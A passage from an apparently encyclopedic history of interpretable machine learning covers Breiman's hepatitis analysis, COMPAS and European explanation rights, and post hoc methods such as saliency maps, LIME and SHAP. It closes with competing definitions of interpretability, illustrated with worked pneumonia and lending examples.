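Averaging can hide a lot in other models. Suppose a model predicts that a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points for half of the patients and raises it by 10 for the others. The partial dependence on the drug is then flat, just as it would be if the drug had no effect on the predictions. Friedman recommended plotting pairs of features when they interact strongly. He fitted a model to 13,317 garnets, predicting how much titanium each contained from its other chemicals and the geological setting. The prediction hardly depended on gallium when there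 was very little zirconium, but depended on it more as zirconium increased. A plot of gallium and zirconium together showed this pattern, which a curve for gallium alone could not.

Friedman preferred this average to one taken only over cases that have the value v, because the second also includes the influence of correlated features. With Friedman's average, however, the analyst may evaluate the model on cases that never occur, such as a dial at 3 with a display at 5. Shuffling a feature has the same drawback.

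He also said that we can learn about the world from these curves only if the fitted model reflects the target function, at least qualitatively. His target function is the optimal predictor, f*, so an accurate model of the pneumonia records would meet this condition and still have a partial dependence curve that falls with asthma.

### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main evidence that an opaque predictor can be more informative than a readable one came from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988), a public dataset with 19 features for each of 155 patients, 32 of whom died. Breiman held out a random tenth of the patients, fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to the rest, and repeated this 100 times. He then tried predicting from only the features that seemed most important. The last column converts his error rates into numbers of patients.

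| Method | Error | Mistakes per 155 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess survival | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression, features 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression, feature 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression, feature 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest, all features | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest, feature 12 or feature 17 | 14.3% | 22 |

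In the full regression, features 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their uncertainty, the measure analysts usually use to decide which features matter. In the forest, features 12 and 17 had by far the highest permutation importance. Breiman gave only the feature numbers, but the column order in *hepatitis*, a description of the data for users of the programming language R, shows which features these are. Features 7 and 11 are loss of appetite and spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin. Feature 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and feature 17 is the level of albumin, a protein that the liver makes.

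Ascites and albumin were highly correlated, and a forest with both did no better than a forest with either one. Breiman thought this explained why an earlier selection of features had proved unstable. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had drawn 500 random samples from the same patients and repeated the selection in each. None of the four features that the earlier analysis had picked was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and Diaconis and Efron concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously. Breiman argued that ascites and albumin stand in for each other, so a model that includes one tends to leave out the other. Figures in Efron's comment weaken this explanation. At least one of the two was selected in 60% of the samples, but feature 19, which concerns the examination of liver tissue, was selected in 59% alone.

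### Does better prediction give better information?

Breiman generalized from the example, concluding that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the process behind the data. The results do give good reason to distrust the regression. It made only about five fewer mistakes than someone who always guesses survival, and its two leading features predicted worse than that guess. The coefficients alone would not have revealed this. Breiman also shuffled features in the regression, as he had in the forest, to check whether the way of measuring importance explained the difference. Ascites and albumin were still not among the regression's top three features.

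The case for trusting the forest is weaker, because the gap between error rates of 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight patients. An error rate from 155 patients has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, and repeating the random split 100 times doesn't add patients. Comparing both methods on the same people makes the difference somewhat more certain than those figures suggest, but the difference is still a small basis for a general rule.

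The scores on ascites alone also suggest that the numbers are imprecise. The forest scored 14.3% and the regression 15.7%, even though the records list ascites only as present or absent, which leaves very few possible rules for a model that uses nothing else. The difference probably comes from the random splits or the handling of missing values, not from the forest's greater complexity. OpenML, another public repository, lists 5 missing values for ascites, 16 for albumin and 67 for a blood-clotting test, and Breiman did not explain how he dealt with them.

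Breiman passed over another result in the table, that a logistic regression on ascites alone, a shorter and more readable model, made fewer mistakes than one on all 19 features. The full regression therefore did poorly at least partly because it had to estimate 19 coefficients from 155 patients.

Even if the forest's ranking is right, it only measures how useful each feature is for prediction. A failing liver makes less albumin, and low albumin lets fluid collect in the abdomen. Both features therefore indicate how badly the liver is damaged, which is why either can replace the other as a predictor. But a treatment that raised albumin and did nothing else for the liver wouldn't necessarily save lives.

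### What "important" means

Efron asked in what sense a feature such as ascites is important. Breiman conceded that the question had puzzled him on and off for a long time and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He still held that the more accurately a model predicts, the more people can trust the features it identifies as important.

Hoadley raised an objection that amounts to the Rashomon effect applied to Breiman's own method. In his experience, if a feature x1 was important in an accurate opaque predictor, someone could usually build an equally accurate one from other features, and x1 would have no importance in that second model.

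Nineteen years later Efron tested the idea on genes. Breiman had used a forest to rank 4,682 genes from 81 lymphoma samples and had presented the ranking as scientifically interesting. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, used data on 6,033 genes from 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. He trained a forest on 51 of the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51. He then removed the most important gene and trained a new forest, which made no mistakes. Forests trained without the top 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 genes made between one and three mistakes. When he removed all 348 genes that had any importance in the original forest, the new forest relied on 364 other genes and again made no mistakes.

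The importance scores correctly identified the 348 genes that the first forest used. But a biologist looking for the genes involved in prostate cancer would have had no reason to prefer those 348 to the next 364. Efron's explanation was that very many genes are weakly related to the disease, and a forest can combine almost any large group of them into a good prediction.

He also worked out an idealised case in which N₀ genes have no connection to a disease and N₁ genes all have the same modest connection. As N₀ grows, accurate prediction is possible if N₁ grows in proportion to √N₀, but identifying the relevant genes requires N₁ to grow in proportion to N₀. If the irrelevant genes increase from 100 to 10,000, the relevant ones have to increase tenfold for prediction but a hundredfold for identification. A model can therefore predict very well from data that are not good enough to show which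 features matter, which is a serious problem for Breiman's inference from a model's accuracy to the information it provides.

### Predictions under changed conditions

David Cox, an eminent statistician, disagreed with Breiman more fundamentally. In his comment he accepted that an opaque predictor may be the better choice when future cases resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But scientists and governments often need predictions for conditions that differ from those in the data. Cox's examples included the future course of Britain's epidemic of variant CJD, a fatal brain disease, and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays in the United States by 10%. He thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

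A doctor deciding whether to send home an asthmatic with pneumonia faces the same kind of question. Breiman agreed with Cox about the examples. He wrote that when data are scarce and someone has to make a decision, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. But he disagreed with Cox about how common such cases are, and complained that Cox had overlooked most of the successful uses of algorithmic models.

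Efron later found that conditions can change even within one dataset. With the 102 men in the prostate study divided at random, the forest misclassified 1 of the 51 men in the test set. When he instead trained it on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it misclassified 12. He suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men in that order and that their laboratory methods had shifted slightly over time. A random split would not reveal such a shift, because it puts early and late cases in both the training and test data. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the original forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer. He also acknowledged that Breiman had foreseen the success of prediction algorithms better than he had.

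In 2001 Efron objected that "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones. The equations of general relativity are harder to understand than Newton's, and quantum mechanics is harder still, but physicists accept them as the best descriptions available and extract what information they can. The comparison omits that physicists could use general relativity to predict how far the sun would bend starlight before anyone had measured it accurately. A random forest fitted to one hospital's records gives no comparable basis for predicting what would happen if the hospital treated its patients differently.

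## Opaque predictors in decisions about people, 2012 to 2018

After 2012, far more people followed Breiman's advice to build the most accurate predictor first, and then had to work out how to study it. That year a deep neural network (one with many layers) won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Deep networks were also overtaking older methods in speech recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) attributes the renewed interest to larger training sets, faster processors and better protection against overfitting. It adds that nobody clearly understood why the networks worked, so people had to improve them by trial and error.

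Lenders, hospitals and courts were already using scores to make decisions about people. American lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s. The pneumonia project had shown how an accurate model could endanger patients. Most of these scores came from fairly simple formulas, but the people affected often could not see those formulas. Between 2016 and 2018, concerns about secret scores and unreadable neural networks came together in one field.

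### A score that defendants could not check

Courts in several American states use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, kept the formula secret. Staff fill in a questionnaire of 137 items, none of which is race, from criminal records and the defendant's answers. The program then returns scores from 1 to 10.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the risk scores that Northpointe's COMPAS software gave to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public-records request and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing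 for both groups, because similar shares of black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct, but black defendants in these records reoffended at a higher rate, and when rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards of fairness.

Secrecy had little to do with that part of the dispute, because anyone can calculate error rates from scores and outcomes, and publishing the formula would not have settled which standard to prefer. It did matter when ProPublica tried to find out how the score was related to race. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores and reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal record. Breiman had criticised this kind of inference in the salary study, since the coefficient for race depends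 on whether the rest of the regression has the right form. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker later argued that ProPublica's regression had the wrong form. In their analysis, COMPAS depended on age in a way that the regression left out. Once they allowed for this, they found little sign of a separate dependence on race, though they too had to guess at the formula from its outputs.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy of COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016. A judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret. The court allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers on his questionnaire and that the score had not determined his sentence. But it required written warnings to accompany the scores,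 including a warning that the company behind COMPAS does not disclose how the program weighs its factors.

Checking the answers on a risk questionnaire is of limited use without knowing how the tool weights them. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported on Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down after he received a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez discovered that a staff member had answered one of the questions wrongly, but he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score, and nobody would correct it.

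### The right to an explanation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It also entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the non-binding preamble mentions an explanation of a particular decision. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the law would in effect create a right to explanation, and many computer scientists cited this as a reason for their work. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the law guaranteed only a general description of the system.

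The disagreement was largely about how to read a repeated phrase. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, points out that the phrase about "meaningful information" appears both in the articles on what organisations must tell people in advance and in Article 15, on what they must tell people who ask. If the phrase means the same in each place, a general description is enough, because no decision exists yet when an organisation gives advance notice. The opposing argument is that a person who asks about a decision would gain nothing from Article 15 if the reply only repeated the notice.

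The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in February 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, describes an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

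The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow it. The Court suggested telling her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin.

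The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, notes that these include assessing people's creditworthiness.

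Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the 2025 ruling reduced the number of cases in which it applies. Radtke thinks it remains useful mainly for explaining the AI system's role in the wider procedure, such as how several systems interacted. *Déjà vu?* (2025) also concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR. As worded, Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR's restriction concerns decisions made by computer alone.

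As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then unless their designs change significantly. A lender that keeps an old scoring system could therefore avoid Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still apply.

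Courts have yet to work out much of the detail. Metikoš and Ausloos argue in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025) that case law on the GDPR can guide the interpretation of the AI Act, which leaves many legal questions open. The GDPR may also change. The Commission had proposed altering the article on automated decisions, but in March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* that a draft from the member states' governments had dropped the proposal.

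### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded interpretability research and helped to popularise the name "explainable artificial intelligence", or XAI. It announced a programme of that name in August 2016, which ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA intended the programme for people who work with AI systems, such as an analyst deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation or a soldier supervising an autonomous vehicle. They need to know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it.

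DARPA's programme funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Some teams tried to make deep networks learn features that people could recognise, and some worked on models with a more readable structure. Others treated the model as opaque and tried to infer an explanation from its behaviour. DARPA wanted the teams to test their explanations on users, for instance by measuring whether people did a task better with an explanation than without one. Michie had set a similar standard in 1988, though he wanted people to perform better by themselves after learning from the machine.

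### Saliency maps

Most of the popular methods of this period produced post hoc explanations, in which a separate method gives an account of a model after training. For image networks the simplest was the saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced. If S(x) is the network's score for a class such as "dog", the map shows for each pixel j

|∂S/∂xⱼ|

This slope is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. The computer gets the slopes for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, using the same calculation as in training. The map is bright where small changes would affect the score most. These areas often coincide with the object, and the same paper used them to help find the object's outline without training another network for that purpose.

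A slope describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a score rises as a feature goes from 0 to 5 and then stays at its maximum. At 8 the slope is zero, so the map would leave the feature dark even though removing it would sharply lower the score. Covering part of an image and measuring how much the score falls, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* did, avoids this problem but requires running the network once for every position of the cover. Neither method shows which property of an area mattered, such as its colour or shape.

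### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that produces a short list of reasons for any classifier's prediction. Like TREPAN, it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it approximates the model only near the case being explained.

Consider an invented lender whose model gives a borrower a 20% risk of default. The borrower has missed payments and has high debts. LIME begins by describing the case in simple terms, here whether each of these two facts is present. It then perturbs the case by switching facts off, and queries the model for its prediction on each variant. Variants that resemble the original get more weight. If D is the distance between them, the weight is

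exp(−D²/σ²)

where the user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. In this example each missing fact halves the weight.

| Missed payments | High debts | Predicted risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 1 |
| Yes | No | 14% | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | 12% | 1/2 |
| No | No | 10% | 1/4 |

The last step is to fit a simple model to these predictions. LIME usually fits a linear one, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. With z1 for missed payments and z2 for high debts, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not, the result is about

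g = 8.2 + 6.7·z1 + 4.7·z2

The explanation therefore attributes 6.7 percentage points of risk to missed payments and 4.7 to high debts. The formula puts this borrower's risk at 19.6%, slightly below the model's 20%. No linear formula can match all four predictions, because the two facts raise the risk by 10 points together but by only 4 and 2 separately.

The coefficients also depend on σ, the width of the neighbourhood. They are 6 and 4 if all four rows count equally, and approach 8 and 6 if LIME gives almost all the weight to the borrower's own case. The lender's model is the same either way, and no width is obviously correct.

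Real cases have too many features for LIME to try every combination, so it draws a random sample of variants, often several thousand, and limits the explanation to perhaps ten features. It creates the variants by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of similar pixels in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a photograph in which Google's Inception network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that this method cannot express some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no set of patches can show why.

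### Headers, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also showed that an explanation can reveal a fault that is not apparent from test error. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, with 94.0% accuracy on the test data. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same source and had the same headers, so relying on these words improved test accuracy too. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

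They then removed many of these words by hand and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test data but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test error would have picked the worse classifier. People with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing LIME's explanations for a few posts, because the explanations showed which words each classifier relied on and they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

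The best-known experiment in the paper used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow, whatever the animal looked like. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

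| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is large and is good evidence that the explanations helped these students notice the snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen students already distrusted the classifier, and all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and no good classifier that the students should have trusted. A highlighted patch is also an ideal way to show this particular fault. Later researchers tested LIME and similar methods under harder conditions.

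### Dividing a prediction among its features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, criticised LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Others had already applied Shapley values to statistical models. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, cites examples from 2001 and 2014.

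Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and let M be the number of features. The credit for feature j is

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature j is added to the features in S. The fraction in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when the features are revealed one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, over all possible orders.

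The lender's two features can be added in only two orders, each with a weight of 1/2. If missed payments come first, they raise the prediction from 10 to 14, a change of 4. If they come after high debts, they raise it from 12 to 20, a change of 8. Their credit is the average, 6. High debts raise the prediction by 2 if they come first and by 6 if they come after missed payments, so their credit is 4. The starting prediction of 10 plus the credits of 6 and 4 equals the final prediction of 20.

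Lundberg and Lee called this last property local accuracy. They also required that a missing feature get no credit, and they required consistency, meaning that a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. Using earlier results from game theory, they proved that among explanations that add up a credit for each feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

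The proof also connects the two methods. Suppose someone fits LIME's linear formula to the lender's predictions, but requires it to match the model exactly when both facts are absent and when both are present, and gives the other two rows equal weight. The coefficients are then 6 and 4. For more features, Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make the regression return Shapley values in the same way. The regression is useful because it can work from a sample of the feature combinations, whose number doubles with every feature and exceeds a billion at 30.

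The theorem gives a unique answer only after someone has defined v(S), which is a matter of choice because most models can't make a prediction with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the average prediction among cases that share the known values, which preserves the links between features. To make this easier to calculate, their general-purpose method then treated the features as independent, ignoring those links. Chen and colleagues later compared these two rules. Both satisfy the three properties, so a user can't choose between them on that basis.

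### Different reasons for wanting an explanation

Papers of the period often gave several reasons at once for explaining a model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) mentions increasing users' trust, checking for properties such as fairness, and finding errors. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve another.

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 15%, and the borrower wants to contest the refusal or at least reverse it. Without the high debts, the model would predict a risk of 14% and the lender would accept the application. But Shapley values give the debts a credit of 4, which suggests that the risk would still be 16%. The credits are correct as averages over both orders, but the borrower needs to know what happens when one fact changes and the other stays. A counterfactual explanation shows this directly. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation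 under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, also judges explanations by what people can do with them. It argues that people must learn enough to recognise an error or a breach of their rights and complain about it.

Developers looking for faults in a model are less interested in any one borrower. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patients' identification numbers were strongly associated with the diagnosis. A model that used the numbers would score well in testing but be useless for new patients. A developer who saw "patient ID" listed as a reason for a prediction would spot the problem at once. To help developers find such faults without reading thousands of explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that selects a small, varied set of predictions to explain.

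Trust is a more ambiguous aim. Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned that people won't use a model they don't trust, and cited evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. But in the husky experiment, they counted the explanations as a success because trust fell. A company that only wants customers to accept its decisions could use reassuring explanations of a bad model, so an increase in trust is not evidence that an explanation is good.

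A lender that explains its decisions with LIME may not comply with the law, because the Court of Justice requires a description of the procedure actually applied and LIME only approximates it. In the invented example, the approximation missed the borrower's predicted risk by only 0.4 percentage points, but the error can be much larger for a complicated model. Courts have not yet settled how close the approximation must be.

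Some researchers also hoped to make discoveries. Lundberg and Lee wrote that interpreting predictions "supports understanding of the process being modeled". But an economist can't tell from a credit of 6 for missed payments, any more than from a regression coefficient, whether missing payments leads to default or both result from something else, such as losing a job.

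## Attempts to define interpretability, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 researchers were publishing many methods that they called interpretable, usually without defining the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considered whether this was because everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or because the term had no settled meaning. Lipton concluded that the term covered several distinct ideas, because papers gave very different reasons for wanting interpretability and claimed very different properties for their models.

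Two invented models make it easier to compare the definitions that researchers have proposed since. Both predict the risk of death from the records of the same pneumonia patients. One is a decision tree with two questions:

| Patient | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Under 65 | 4% |
| 65 or over, with asthma | 6% |
| 65 or over, without asthma | 18% |

The other is a neural network with 46 input features, two layers of 100 internal units each, and 14,901 parameters. It predicts slightly better than the tree. Both models have learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, because these hospitals send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A reader can see this pattern in the tree but could not find it by reading the network's parameters.

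### Why people want interpretability

Lipton observed that people ask for an interpretation when a model's score on test data doesn't capture everything they care about. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but ethics is hard to express in a loss function. Lipton found five motives for interpretability in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

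Trust is the vaguest of these. If it means expecting accurate predictions, a low test error is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It can also mean feeling comfortable with a model, or being willing to let it make decisions. In that last sense, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a doctor and the network each misjudge 5% of patients. The hospital loses no accuracy by relying on the network if they misjudge the same patients, but a doctor should keep checking it if it fails on patients whom any doctor would judge correctly.

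Researchers interested in causality hope that a model's associations will suggest causes they can test by experiment. Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. The pneumonia models would stop working if a hospital used them to decide who needs intensive care. Lipton's other example is credit scoring, where the company FICO chose logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same, which makes them no more able to repay. Knowing how a score works makes it easier to manipulate, so an interpretable model may become less reliable once people understand it.

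Lipton used "informativeness" to mean giving people more to work with than a bare prediction. A student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference can't combine the advice with what they already know. A diagnostic model could help a doctor by showing similar past patients, even if this revealed nothing about the model's calculations. Fairness instead requires decisions that people can contest. An explanation helps with this only if someone could prove it wrong and get the decision changed as a result.

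The tree serves some of these purposes well. A patient could show that the hospital had recorded the wrong age, and a doctor can combine the tree's two questions with other knowledge about the patient. But reading the tree provides no evidence about what asthma does to the lungs.

### Transparency and post hoc interpretability

Lipton divided the properties that people call interpretability into transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which means getting useful information out of a trained model without necessarily understanding how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding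 the training procedure, for example by being able to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

| Property | Two-question tree | Network with 14,901 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, in seconds | No: 14,700 multiplications per prediction, or about 41 hours at ten seconds each |
| Decomposability | Yes | Only the inputs have a clear meaning |
| Algorithmic transparency | Partly: each step is easy to follow, but slightly different data can produce a different tree | No proof that training will find the best parameters |
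| Post hoc interpretability | Possible but hardly needed | Possible, for example with LIME or Shapley values |

Many researchers took it for granted that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton disagreed, because simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A linear model that predicts a disease from 20,000 gene measurements needs 20,000 multiplications for each patient, which is more than the pneumonia network needs. Some neural networks, on the other hand, are tiny. The invented lender's model that served to illustrate LIME could be this one, where z1 is 1 for a borrower with missed payments and z2 is 1 for a borrower with high debts:

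u1 = max(0, z1),  u2 = max(0, z2),  u3 = max(0, z1 + z2 − 1)

risk = 10 + 4·u1 + 2·u2 + 4·u3

A person can check in a minute that the network returns 20% for a borrower with both problems, 14% or 12% for a borrower with one, and 10% for a borrower with neither. Even the internal unit u3 has a clear meaning, since it is above zero only when both problems are present. This network is much easier to simulate than the gene model, but the gene model has more algorithmic transparency, so which of the two is more interpretable depends on the property being compared.

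Simulatability can mean that a person can follow the model on a single case or that they can understand the whole model. A person can easily trace one patient through a decision tree with 20 questions per case, but such a tree can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in.

Decomposability requires features that people understand. Neural networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match their accuracy. An analyst who replaces a network with a linear model may therefore end up with simpler parameters but inputs that are harder to understand. A doctor learns little from a weight of 0.3 on a feature that combines twelve hourly measurements in a complicated way.

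People have none of the three kinds of transparency. They can give reasons for a decision, but the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. Lipton mentions admissions officers who attribute decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or gender. A developer who designs explanations to satisfy users could produce ones that are just as plausible and misleading, even by accident. Lipton therefore asks researchers to specify which kind of interpretability they are claiming and, for post hoc methods, to show that the explanations achieve a stated purpose.

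### Understandable terms and incomplete problems

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to people in terms they can understand. The tree meets this definition as it stands, and the network meets it if someone can supply an explanation. But the definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, so the network could meet it with an understandable but false explanation, such as "the network ignores asthma".

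Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when they have specified a problem incompletely, so that something they care about is missing from the loss and the tests. People don't need it for a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because its mistakes do little harm, or for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which engineers have studied thoroughly and tested in real use.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't make such a calculation for a consideration that nobody has included. For example, a medical system might choose drugs to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking them. Safety is another example, because developers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Science is a third, because nobody can write down a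 formula for knowledge and tell a computer to maximise it.

The pneumonia models fit this account closely. Records from ten million more patients would make the tree's 6% figure more precise, but the figure would still describe patients who received intensive care, so it would not help a doctor decide who needs it. A doctor can notice this fault by reading the tree, but would need an explanation to discover the same fault in the network.

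### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability by a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how much effort they require and how closely they resemble real use.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks and the people who normally do them. For the pneumonia models, doctors could decide on admissions with the tree, with the network alone, or with the network and an explanation, and researchers could count the bad decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommended comparing the results with how well people do when another person gives the explanation.

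Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with people who have no special training. Participants might see an explanation and a new patient's data, then predict the model's output or work out what change to the data would alter it. Almost anyone could do this with the two-question tree. Yet a participant could get every answer right and still believe that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because the task tests only knowledge of the model.

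Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher calculates a proxy for understanding, such as the number of questions in a decision tree, as Craven and Shavlik had done with TREPAN. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted this mainly where earlier experiments had shown that the proxy reflects what people understand. They noted that a smaller model isn't always better, because experts may prefer a somewhat larger one that includes facts they already know. The time available also matters, since a doctor at the bedside may have seconds to read an explanation, while a biologist can spend days on one. Later experiments on users examined many of these issues.

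### Contrastive and selective explanations

In 2019 Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He thought most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They also expect one or two causes, not a complete list.

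The tree gives a 70-year-old without asthma a risk of 18%. Her age explains why it isn't 4%, and not having asthma explains why it isn't 6%. Her doctor can find either explanation by comparing two rows of the table. With the network, someone has to search the 46 features in her record for changes that would lower the prediction. There may be many, and choosing which to mention is a matter of judgement. A lender could use that freedom to give applicants the true reason least likely to make them complain.

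An explanation can also take the form people prefer and still mislead them. "Because she doesn't have asthma" correctly describes the tree, but a doctor who took it as a statement about the disease would come to believe something false.

### Knowledge about the data and knowledge about the model

In the preprint of *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) defined the field as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. The published version added relationships learned by the model, which can be absent from the data if, for instance, the model learned them through an accident of training. An auditor needs to know about these relationships, which the preprint's wording left out by covering only what a scientist would look for.

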